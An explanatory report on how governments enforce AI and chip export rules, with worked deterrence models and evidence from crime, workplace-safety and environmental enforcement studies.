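# Enforcing rules on AI and computing power: how resources and timing affect compliance

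## What rules govern AI and computing power, and who enforces them?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by restricting who may obtain the specialised chips that AI models run on and by placing duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. Both kinds of rule need a public body that can find out when a company has broken them and act on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, does this for American chips. It writes and enforces export controls, which are rules that allow certain goods or technology to go abroad only with a government licence. In the European Union (EU), the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide the most widely used kind of model. Several American states have their own laws and enforcers.

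### Why regulators look at chips

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The usual case for regulating AI through compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of a model. Once someone has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and no authority can recall the copies. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that nobody else can use while one company is using it.

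Training a leading model also takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres in the largest size class in 2023. Few companies make the hardware. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government with influence over two or three such firms can therefore affect most of the world's supply.

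AI chips are easy to count in bulk. The research organisation Epoch AI counts chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By then, according to Epoch AI, vendors had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The gap of four million rests on a guess about how long buyers take to install chips, and it is as large as all the compute that the same analysis attributes to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined. Even a good estimate of the world total therefore does little to show where a particular shipment of chips has gone. Yet according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors often need to know where a chip is before they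 can check anything else about how it is used.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governing AI through compute has limits. Some small, specialised models could be dangerous without using much compute, better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and running a copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it.

### The rules

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and it usually refuses those licences. The terms change often. In January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports, BIS began considering some sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, instead of presuming refusal.

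The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Providers must document how they built their models. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents, among other duties.

In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to state officials.

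International agreements on AI compute are still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys several, including an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a treaty on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These proposals rely on devices, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, that no one has yet built to the standard a treaty would need.

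Ansari finds a similar gap in the rules already in force. Thresholds like the EU's rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Export controls assume that someone can verify where a chip is and what it is doing after the sale, but the controls don't provide a way to do this, so people have to provide one.

### The five steps of enforcement

An enforcer has to learn of a possible violation, investigate it, decide whether to act, impose a sanction and make it take effect. A hypothetical shipment illustrates these steps under the American chip rules. In April, a distributor in California delivers 2,000 advanced chips to a data-centre company in Southeast Asia, a permitted buyer. Within days, the buyer sends them on to a firm in China that has no licence to receive them. Moving controlled goods from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one is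 called diversion.

Nobody in Washington knows about the diversion yet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might hear of it from an informant, a bank or the distributor itself. It might also carry out an end-use check, in which officials visit a site to see whether exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and are being used as stated. BIS has few people for these visits, with only 12 officers posted abroad according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. If no one visits the data centre, the diversion may never be officially recorded as a violation. The detection rate is the share of violations that the enforcer learns about. Suppose that an officer does visit in September and finds an empty hall.

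The file now goes to an agent in the United States, who has to trace payments and shipping papers through several countries and work out whether the distributor ignored warning signs. An engineer has to confirm that the chips required a licence. BIS field agents carry 23 cases each on average, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI, so the file waits until February. The investigation then runs until December.

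*Part 766*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules of procedure, allows officials to drop a case, send a warning letter, negotiate a settlement or bring formal charges. They can also refer the case to the Justice Department, which alone can prosecute.

American law leaves the choice of whether to enforce a rule almost wholly to the agency. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. It reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every technical violation, so it has to consider whether its resources would do more good elsewhere, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether it has enough resources to act at all. Congress can limit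 this discretion by writing priorities into a statute. Justice Marshall agreed with the outcome but thought the presumption was a mistake. He would have had courts review refusals while giving the agency the benefit of the doubt. Under the majority's view, if BIS decides not to pursue the case over the shipment, a court is unlikely to make it do so.

BIS charges the distributor by formal letter. The distributor has 30 days to answer and can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, a government official who hears such cases. The judge recommends a decision, and the head of BIS has 30 days to confirm, change or cancel it. The rules allow one year from the distributor's answer for the whole proceeding, though the judge can extend that for good cause. In this case, the final order is a fine, issued in November, 31 months after the chips left the permitted buyer.

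The Bureau of Industry and Security can suspend or defer a fine, for instance when a company has little ability to pay, and may have to go to court to collect one. The foreign buyer may have closed down by then. Even if the distributor pays in full, the chips remain in China, though the fine may discourage other distributors.

Extra officers and agents could shorten only part of those 31 months: the five before anyone noticed, the five the file spent waiting, and perhaps the ten of investigation. They would do little to shorten the last eleven, most of which give the accused time to answer. BIS can act faster through a renewable temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from American exports for up to 180 days without a prior hearing. To get one, its officials must show that a violation is about to happen or likely to recur. An order could stop the distributor's next shipment, but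 only if someone had noticed the previous one.

### What an enforcer needs

Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, skills, information and legal powers a body has for finding and acting on violations. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores governments on a similar list that also includes a clear mandate and independence. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. An office with the legal right to inspect an AI model gains little from it if nobody on the staff knows how, and skilled engineers without a right of access can only request it.

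*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that enforcement of the AI Act ultimately depends on the skilled people available to the AI Office and national authorities, and notes that both are recruiting from the same small pool.

Legal powers are the easiest part of enforcement to look up, but *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of laws against misinformation, concludes that they do not show capacity on their own. It proposes recording staff, funding, caseloads and published outcomes instead. Its South Korean case shows how hard it is to separate the effects of resources and legal powers afterwards. Apprehensions rose in 2024, when the police set up a dedicated task force, but legislators changed the law in the same period, so either change may have contributed.

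### Three kinds of delay

The 31 months in the invented case are an enforcement lag, the time between a violation and an effective response to it. Delay can also begin before there is any violation.

A legislature may create a duty before it gives the enforcer its powers. The AI Act's duties applied to new general-purpose models from August 2025, but the AI Office could investigate and fine their providers only from August 2026, according to the law firm WSGR. A period when a duty applies but the enforcer cannot yet punish a breach is called a grace period. Lawmakers usually include one deliberately, to give regulated companies and the enforcer time to prepare.

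A harmful practice may continue for years before anyone writes a rule against it. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy advanced chips began renting time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power, and it can apply to chips already installed, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes.

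Although this appears to be a case of a late rule, BIS maintains that its October 2023 rule had already prohibited the practice, a position that the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts with some incredulity. If BIS is right, enforcement lagged for three years while companies openly violated the rule, but if the companies are right, no rule prohibited the practice during those years. The remedy depends on who is right, because more investigators in 2024 could have shortened an enforcement lag but could not have stopped a practice that was still lawful.

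### Too few resources, too little power, or no wish to act

Weak enforcement looks much the same from outside whatever its cause, because violations have no consequences. The shipment that waited five months for an agent is an example of a resource shortage, which more money would help fix.

More money would not help a regulator that lacks the legal power to act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies nine dedicated AI regulators, five of which, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. A regulator's legal power can also be uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority to remote access, but it then issued the November 2026 rule under existing law. WilmerHale's *US Government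 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also suggests that the government may have been divided over whether to issue the rule, because BIS attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Legal doubt and reluctance to act may both have delayed the rule.

*Voting for Forbearance* (Holland, 2015) examines why Latin American politicians tolerate squatters and unlicensed street vendors. It defines forbearance as intentional and revocable leniency towards violations, which means that officials could enforce the rule, choose not to, and can change their minds. A government that is unable to enforce the rule is merely weak. If officials have given up the right to enforce it, they have in effect made the conduct legal.

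American chip policy offers a clear example of a government choosing not to enforce a rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records that four months later the new head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it. The rule stayed on the books until November 2026, and it went unenforced because of that instruction rather than a shortage of agents. Guidance from May 2026 also comes close to Holland's definition. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had received without the required licence, "until further notice". The softer line on H200 sales is different because BIS changed what it would permit, and an exporter who obtains a licence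 breaks no rule.

Inability and unwillingness to enforce rules are harder to tell apart than these cases suggest. Holland expects a government without staff to fail equally everywhere, so selective failure points to a choice. But she also warns that governments can withhold resources to avoid enforcement. A small budget may therefore be deliberate, and its size alone doesn't show whether the politicians overseeing the enforcer wanted more enforcement than they paid for.

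## How much enforcement does it take to make firms comply?

Most economic work on enforcement starts from a model that Gary Becker published in 1968 and reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money another way. Violators face different costs and benefits from other people but need not differ in character.

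In the simplest model, a violation brings a gain *B*, the chance of punishment is *p* and the fine is *F*. A firm that cares only about its average profit will comply when the expected sanction, *p* × *F*, is greater than *B*. The expected sanction shrinks if the penalty comes late. An enforcer's staff, money and information mostly affect *p*, while the legislature sets the limits on *F*. If an agency does not want to act, *p* is close to zero however many inspectors it has.

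### A dealer's calculation

In a made-up example, a dealer buys a batch of AI chips for 100 and can resell it to a forbidden buyer for 150 to 200, a gain of 50 to 100. If one in four such sales leads to a fine of twice the purchase price, the expected fine is 0.25 × 200, or 50, so smuggling is profitable at any resale price above 150. Raising the fine to four times the purchase price raises the expected fine to 100, which deters sales at any price below 200. Keeping the lower fine but punishing half of all such sales would have the same effect, but it would probably take many more agents, while a higher fine requires only a change in the law.

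Deterrence also depends on how the law defines the fine. If the fine is twice the resale price, the expected fine on a sale at 150 is 75 instead of 50, and the lower multiple is enough to deter every sale below 200.

Punishing one violation in four is harder than it may sound. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin points out that the chance of punishment is the product of the chances at each stage from arrest to sentence. An enforcer that notices half of all violations, investigates 70 per cent of those and penalises 70 per cent of the firms it investigates will punish slightly less than a quarter of violations.

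Prison adds to the expected sanction. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they place on their lost freedom. If the dealer would pay 1,000 to stay out of prison and has a 5 per cent chance of going there, the threat adds another 50, as much as the lower fine. A company cannot go to prison, so this threat has to deter the managers who would approve the sale.

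A trading ban penalises the company itself by stopping its lawful sales. If the dealer earns 400 a year from those sales and one smuggled batch in four leads to a one-year ban, the ban adds 100 to the expected sanction per batch. It adds nothing for a shell company that has no lawful sales to lose.

Fines have a similar weakness, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the theory, Heyes (2000) calls a firm "judgement proof" beyond that point. If the dealer's company holds assets of only 40 and the owners have already taken out the profit, smuggling pays even when the authorities catch every sale. Large corporations can also become judgement proof by moving their riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, and Heyes cites evidence that American firms have done so to limit their liability for pollution. The enforcer would need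 the power to hold the parent company or the people behind it liable, since more inspectors would not solve this problem.

Where fines can rise freely, the formula implies that regulators can save money on detection by setting higher fines. A 1 per cent chance of a fine of 5,000 has the same expected value as a 25 per cent chance of a fine of 200, and it takes far fewer investigators. Becker thought similar reasoning lay behind the practice in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries of combining severe punishments with a low chance of conviction. But he thought this approach could fail, because some offenders enjoy risk and will accept a small chance of ruin, and because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty seems excessive.

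The size of a fine also affects how far a violator goes. Heyes notes that once a firm has decided to break a rule, only the extra penalty for going further restrains it. A dealer who has smuggled ten chips has no reason to stop before a thousand if the fine is a flat 200, but does if the fine grows with the value of the shipment.

### When violators outnumber the available cases

So far *p* has been fixed, but in practice it depends on how many other firms are breaking the rule, because an enforcer with a small staff can handle only so many cases. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) analyzed the consequences in *The dynamics of deterrence*.

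Suppose a rule covers 100 firms, and each firm gains 2 a year by breaking it. The fine is 10, and the enforcer can punish at most ten firms a year.

| Firms violating | Chance that each is punished | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 25 | 40% | 4 |
| 50 | 20% | 2 |
| 75 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 1 |

When fewer than 50 firms are violating the rules, the expected fine is greater than the gain, so violators lose money and go back to complying. Above 50, violating is profitable, so other firms join in, and each new violator makes violating safer for the rest. An enforcer with the same budget can therefore end up with full compliance or none, depending on how many firms are violating at the start.

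The enforcer punishes no firms when all of them comply and ten a year when none do. A high number of penalties may therefore be a sign that deterrence has failed, and a low number may mean either that firms comply or that nobody is checking.

A temporary increase in enforcement capacity can have a lasting effect. If all 100 firms are violating, the enforcer has to punish more than 20 a year before the expected fine exceeds the gain. Once fewer than 50 are still violating, the original ten cases a year are enough. A regime that has worked for years can also collapse after a single bad year. *A Dynamic Theory of Deterrence and Compliance* (Bekar and Carlaw, 2022) presents a later model in which chance plays a larger part and which produces waves of high and low violation instead of a single lasting shift.

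An enforcer that cannot get more staff, even temporarily, can still concentrate the staff it has. Ten cases spread evenly over 100 violators deterred no one, but the enforcer might announce that for now it will pursue only 40 named firms. Each of them then faces a one-in-four chance of punishment and an expected fine of 2.5, so all 40 comply. The enforcer then adds another 40 names while keeping the first group on the list, and finally adds the last 20.

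In theory, authorities who can punish only one violator can make every firm comply by announcing whom they would punish first. Kleiman illustrates this in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) with two people, Al and Bob, who would each pay $10 to comply and $15 if punished. If both violate, each has an even chance of being punished, which costs $7.50 on average, so both violate. Suppose the authorities announce that if both violate, they will punish Al. Al then complies, because violating would certainly cost him $15. Bob would now be the only violator, so he complies too, and nobody is punished. The same reasoning extends to any number of firms in a fixed order, as long as each would rather comply than be the first violator on the list.

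Concentrating enforcement makes up for a shortage of prosecutors much better than for a shortage of information, and an enforcer of chip or AI rules may be short of information too. Kleiman assumes that the authorities see every violation and lack only the capacity to punish them all. If the authorities in the example with 100 firms noticed only one violation in five, even the firm at the top of the list would face an expected fine of just 2, which equals its gain from violating. At any lower detection rate, no order of priority would deter any firm.

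Firms that no fine will deter cause another difficulty. If ten of the 100 would violate regardless of the penalty, and the enforcer put them at the top of its list, they would use up all ten cases every year and the other 90 could violate without being punished. Putting the ten at the bottom works better. The other 90 comply because any of them that violated would be punished before the ten, and the enforcer can then use its ten cases on the firms it cannot deter. But the agency would have to know in advance which firms those were, and it might have trouble explaining to the public why known smugglers came last on its list.

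Hahn (2025), in *Certainty as a foundation for justice*, suggests a way to find out how much enforcement is needed. Under Hawaii's HOPE programme, people on probation take frequent drug tests and receive an immediate but modest punishment for each failure. Most comply or fail only once. The tests identify the few who keep failing, so officials can reserve expensive measures for them.

The targets also have to hear the threat and believe it. The systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* describes a direct and explicit message to likely offenders as a key part of such programmes. Police in High Point, North Carolina, warned drug dealers in person that they would face prosecution unless they stopped. Hahn credits the scheme with a 57 per cent fall in violent crime in the area. But Nagin agrees with the economist Philip Cook that later evaluations found much smaller effects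 than the striking early results. He also reports doubts about whether a scheme that worked in a small city would work in a large one. Concentrated enforcement probably does some good, but the evidence does not show anything like the complete switch to compliance in the model.

### What police and inspectors achieve

Research on crime favours raising the chance of getting caught over raising the penalty. One study that Nagin reviews found that offending in Florida hardly dropped when people turned 18, the age at which they begin to face adult courts and heavier punishment. Another found no effect on homicide from a scheme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent people with criminal records to federal prison for much longer if they used guns. California's "three strikes" law, which threatens repeat offenders with 25 years or more for a third serious crime, appeared to reduce arrests among people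 with two strikes by about 20 per cent, but the cost of the prison places probably far exceeded the benefit.

By contrast, studies have repeatedly found that more police reduce crime. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, the police doubled their patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls reporting crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent compared with similar places. Penalties still have to be somewhat severe. In another randomised trial, people who owed court fines paid when they faced an imminent threat of even a short jail term.

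Nagin concludes that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of punishment does. There is little evidence on whether the chance of conviction or punishment afterwards also deters. He also thinks that police deter mainly by being visible before a crime happens, and that better investigation afterwards probably adds little to an offender's risk. This matters for an agency like BIS, whose agents spend much of their time reconstructing shipments that have already left. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud rose much less. Chip smuggling, which involves false paperwork and intermediary companies, resembles fraud more than street robbery.

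Harsher penalties may also deter companies more than they deter street offenders. According to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research institute, harsher sentences deter little partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A chip distributor with an export lawyer, however, can look up the penalties for breaking export rules.

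From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections lowered injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent, as Levine told Congress in 2012. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied, and they found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales. They measured injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller accident records, which can make safety appear to get worse after a visit.

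Fear of punishment may explain only part of this effect. Levine acknowledges that inspectors may also have told managers about hazards or made them pay more attention to safety. The comparison leaves out firms that improved because they feared a visit that never came, so it may understate the regulator's overall effect.

Extra inspections did much less in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator there to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator was already aiming its own visits at the plants it thought were dirtiest, so most of the extra visits probably went to plants with less to clean up. Some plants it targeted might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations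 based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

California also used random selection and got better results, but it drew its sample from industries it already knew to be dangerous. Together the two studies suggest that the value of another inspector depends heavily on what the agency knows about where to send them. The Indian regulator's choices were better than chance, even though Duflo and colleagues found that it had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

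In a wider review of environmental enforcement, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) found that monitoring and enforcement reduce emissions as well as recorded violations. Shimshack (2019) added in his *Written Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* that inspections and fines improve behaviour both at the plant concerned and at others in the same jurisdiction. Voluntary programmes and advice helped when regulators used them alongside inspections and fines, but not as a substitute. Most of the underlying studies cover large polluters.

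Enforcement has weaker effects where its targets are harder to watch. St. John, Dorward and colleagues (2025), in *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research*, report that the deterrent effect of ranger patrols in protected areas is often small, local and brief, or undetectable. In Indonesia, traders of the babirusa, a protected wild pig, gradually got used to enforcement and stopped reacting to it. In a park, a few rangers have to cover a vast area. The wildlife trade is also more like chip smuggling than factory safety is, because both involve a valuable forbidden good.

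### Why firms comply when fines are small

Many firms seem to break environmental rules far less often than Becker's formula predicts. The puzzle is named after the economist Winston Harrington, who tried to explain it in 1988. According to *Regulatory dealing*, firms comply much of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the firms it does pursue can expect penalties that are small compared with the cost of complying.

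Harrington's explanation is that the agency deals with the same firms for years. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe his model, in which the regulator sorts firms into a cooperative group and an uncooperative one and treats them differently. A firm that gains 2 by violating and has a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 10 will violate, because the expected fine is only 1. But if the agency also puts any firm it catches under close supervision for five years, at a cost to the firm of 3 a year, getting caught costs 25 in total. The expected cost of violating is then 2.5, so the firm does better to comply. The agency can supervise closely because few firms are under supervision at a time.

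*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, in which the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. That would be forbearance in Holland's sense, but it would support enforcement. An outsider who sees only the unpunished violations could easily mistake the bargain for weak enforcement.

Other researchers point to reasons for compliance besides penalties. Gray and Shadbegian mention social norms, company culture and public pressure. St. John and colleagues stress legitimacy, arguing that people are more willing to obey rules when they think the rules and the enforcers are fair. In the Galápagos, for example, fishers who saw the rules as legitimate were less inclined to break them.

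The puzzle may also be smaller than it seems. American agencies have usually listed a plant as compliant unless they could show that it was not. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, that only 3 per cent of the plants listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) examined Norway, where inspectors visit less than once a year and seldom fine violators. Minor violations were common. Serious violations, which carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, were less common, much as Becker's model would predict.

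Firms can therefore comply well even when fines are low, but mostly where the regulator can punish them in other ways or will keep dealing with them for years. Harrington's puzzle gives little reason to expect compliance from a company that can disappear after one shipment.

### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

An enforcer can save capacity by charging less to violators who come forward. The dealer in the earlier example faces a one-in-four chance of a fine of 200, so staying silent after the sale costs 50 on average. If the enforcer accepts a fine of 45 from anyone who confesses, the dealer does better by confessing. Before the sale, the dealer expects to pay 45 instead of 50, so the deterrent is only slightly weaker, and the enforcer no longer has to find the violation.

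According to Heyes, the standard account of this idea is a 1994 paper by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. They point out a second benefit, which is that people who dislike risk prefer a small certain penalty to a gamble on a large one. In a related model by Arun Malik, the regulator audits firms less often but punishes them more often, because it collects penalties from firms it would otherwise have missed.

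When the enforcer lacks the capacity to pursue every violator, confessions can also strengthen the threat against firms that don't confess. Suppose all 100 firms in the earlier example are violating the rules, and 60 of them report themselves and stop. The enforcer can now use its ten cases on the remaining 40, whose expected fine rises from 1 to 2.5. Handling 60 reports takes staff time, but usually much less than proving 60 cases from scratch.

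Leniency cannot replace detection, however. A dealer who thinks the authorities will catch only one sale in 20 expects staying silent to cost 10 on average. That dealer would report a sale only if the fine for doing so were below 10, and a fine that small would do little to deter a sale worth 50 or more. Cutting the fine further lets violators clear their records for a small sum. Authorities would do better to find more of the violations that nobody reports.

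Regular reporting duties work differently because they apply even to firms that have not broken a rule. American state agencies required 84 per cent of water polluters and 28 per cent of air polluters to report on their own compliance, according to a 1990 study that Heyes cites. The regulator can then use the reports to decide what to check. But firms can lie in their reports, so the duty helps only if lying is riskier than admitting a violation.

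### How far these results apply to AI firms and state-backed buyers

The firms in the Californian study had about 34 employees on average. A handful of the world's richest companies make the most powerful AI models, and this difference affects how much enforcement is needed in several ways.

There are so few developers that an enforcer does not have to ration its attention, as it does in Kleiman's model. A regulator could assign a permanent team to each developer, which it could not do for 100 small factories. Developers also have lawful businesses and reputations to lose, and they will deal with the same regulators for years, so Harrington's reasoning applies to them better than to almost anyone. Nagin suggests that for people who are arrested, informal consequences such as lost standing may be far worse than the formal penalty. A developer that loses customers or investors after a public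 finding against it might be in a similar position, though none of these studies measured that.

Suppose a developer would gain a billion dollars by releasing a model without the required safety tests, because it would beat a rival to market, and the law caps the fine at ten million. The fine could not deter the developer even if the regulator caught every violation. The regulator would need the legal power to impose a larger fine or stop the release.

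Rich firms can also fight back in court. Heyes quotes a former head of the EPA as saying that four out of five of his decisions ended up there. In a model by the economist John Kambhu, firms can reduce their penalties either by cleaning up or by hiring lawyers, and a stricter standard leads those already in violation to spend more on lawyers and to pollute more. Clifford Nowell and Jason Shogren likewise found that a higher fine could in some circumstances increase illegal dumping. Both results are theoretical and depend on particular assumptions. They still suggest that an AI regulator's capacity depends on its lawyers as well as its inspectors, because a regulator whose lawyers spend a year on one contested case may be unable to take on another during that time.

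Firms may hide violations as well as contest them. Heyes considers companies that make themselves harder to inspect, for instance by building harmless "sanitized areas" so that an inspector is less likely to find the part of the plant that breaks the rules. He concludes that more frequent inspections encourage such spending, while more thorough ones discourage it. This is a reason for a regulator that supervises a few complicated AI companies to favor long visits by people who understand the systems over many quick ones.

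The experiments also measured averages over many small harms. A 9.4 per cent fall in injuries is a good result for a single inspection, but a similar fall in the chance of a catastrophic release of a dangerous model would leave most of the risk. Rules against rare and irreversible harm need much higher compliance than inspectors achieved in any of these studies.

State-backed buyers fit the model even less well. A foreign government that wants chips for its army or its national AI industry may value them at far more than their market price, and American officials usually cannot fine it. Enforcement therefore has to target the sellers, most of whom care about money, but the buyer can respond by paying them more. If a state-backed buyer offers a dealer 300 for chips that cost 100, the dealer gains 200. Even with a fine of four times the purchase price, the enforcer would have to punish more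 than half of all sales to deter the dealer, compared with a quarter when the resale price was 200.

Pressure on one group of sellers can also create business for another. The police experiments found little sign that crime moved to neighbouring streets, and some found that it fell there too. But Shimshack and two colleagues found that when one American state enforced the Clean Water Act more strictly, competing firms in other states increased their production and their pollution. Chip dealers also supply a shared market. When enforcement drives some of them out, determined buyers will pay the others more, which gives those dealers more reason to take the risk. Buyers may still end up with fewer chips for the same money. Achieving that is a more modest aim than compliance, but a small agency has a better chance of succeeding at it.

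## Does it matter how soon a violation is punished?

The dealer in the earlier examples paid any fine immediately, but real fines often come years after the violation. This delay can weaken enforcement in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### What a delayed fine is worth

A firm can invest the money for a fine until the fine is due. If it earns a return of *r* a year, a fine of *F* due after *T* years costs it *F* × e<sup>−*rT*</sup> in today's money, where e is about 2.718. At 10 per cent a year, a four-year delay reduces the cost to 67 per cent of the fine. For the dealer who faced a one-in-four chance of a fine of 200, that delay reduces the expected sanction from 50 to about 34.

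This loss is modest, since the wait would have to last almost seven years to weaken deterrence as much as halving the chance of punishment would. A legislature can also cancel the loss by charging interest from the date of the violation, because a fine of 298 in four years deters as well as a fine of 200 today. Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues discount punishment in a similar way in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, but add that the authorities may watch suspects more closely while a case is pending, which makes a further offence riskier.

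Delay weakens a punishment more when the violator may be gone before it is imposed. Suppose the dealer's company has roughly a one-in-five chance each year of closing and leaving nothing to collect. This risk works like an extra 20 percentage points on the interest rate, so a four-year wait reduces the fine to only 30 per cent of its value. Freezing the company's assets when the investigation opens would help, but charging interest would not, because nobody would be left to pay it.

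Fast growth can shrink a fine even further. If money put into a young AI company's business doubles each year, 10 million becomes 160 million in four years. A fixed fine of 10 million for breaking a rule therefore costs the company about 6 per cent as much if it arrives four years later as it would if imposed immediately. Few companies can earn such returns for long, and a company with rapidly growing sales is not necessarily earning them. But if revenue doubles every year from 100 million, the same fine falls from 10 per cent of a year's revenue to 0.6 per cent over the four years, and investors are unlikely to notice it.

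A fine set as a share of revenue avoids this problem if the law counts revenue at the time of the penalty. South Korea has both revenue-based fines and fixed caps. Its privacy regulator can now fine companies up to 10 per cent of their revenue for the worst data breaches, up from 3 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea raises data breach fines to 10% of revenue*. Even before the increase, it fined the online retailer Coupang 624.6 billion won. That is more than 20,000 times the maximum fine under the country's AI law, which is 30 million won (about $20,000) regardless of company size.

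### Do people learn more from quick punishment?

Discounting assumes that violators weigh a later penalty against an immediate gain. Quick punishment might also work because people connect it more easily with what they did, or because it convinces them that the threat is real.

Hawaii's HOPE programme for people on probation is the best-known test of whether faster punishment improves compliance. Under the old system, people on probation often failed or missed as many as ten drug tests before an officer reported them to the court (Roodman 2017, *The impacts of incarceration on crime*). Judge Steven Alm introduced random tests, at least weekly at first. Anyone who failed one went before a judge, usually within 72 hours, and then to jail for a short stay.

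Researchers randomly assigned 330 people to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Within a year, police had arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for a new crime, compared with 47 per cent of the others. The HOPE group failed 13 per cent of their drug tests, while the others failed 46 per cent. They also spent about half as many days behind bars, even though the programme jailed people more readily. After 76 months, the gap in arrests had narrowed to 42 per cent against 47 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but only 13 per cent of the HOPE group had returned to prison, compared with 27 per cent of the others. Over a third of the comparison group had joined HOPE by then, so the later figures may understate its effect.

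The results were much weaker elsewhere. The US Justice Department funded a trial of the same approach with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Police arrested 40 per cent of the HOPE group and 44 per cent of those on ordinary probation, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018). New convictions were slightly more common under HOPE (28 per cent against 26 per cent). CrimeSolutions, the department's guide to what works, rates the multi-site programme "Ineffective". A separate trial in Delaware also found little difference in arrests.

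Roodman interprets the four-site trial a little more favourably. The average number of arrests per person fell from 0.83 to 0.70, a difference that would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the programme had no effect. This is still a much weaker result than Hawaii's, and the people involved disagree about why. Kleiman, who had helped to evaluate the original programme, blamed a rigid design that ignored local conditions. Alm blamed departures from his model, and argued that HOPE had always combined punishment with treatment and rewards. Roodman points out that the copies generally offered treatment too.

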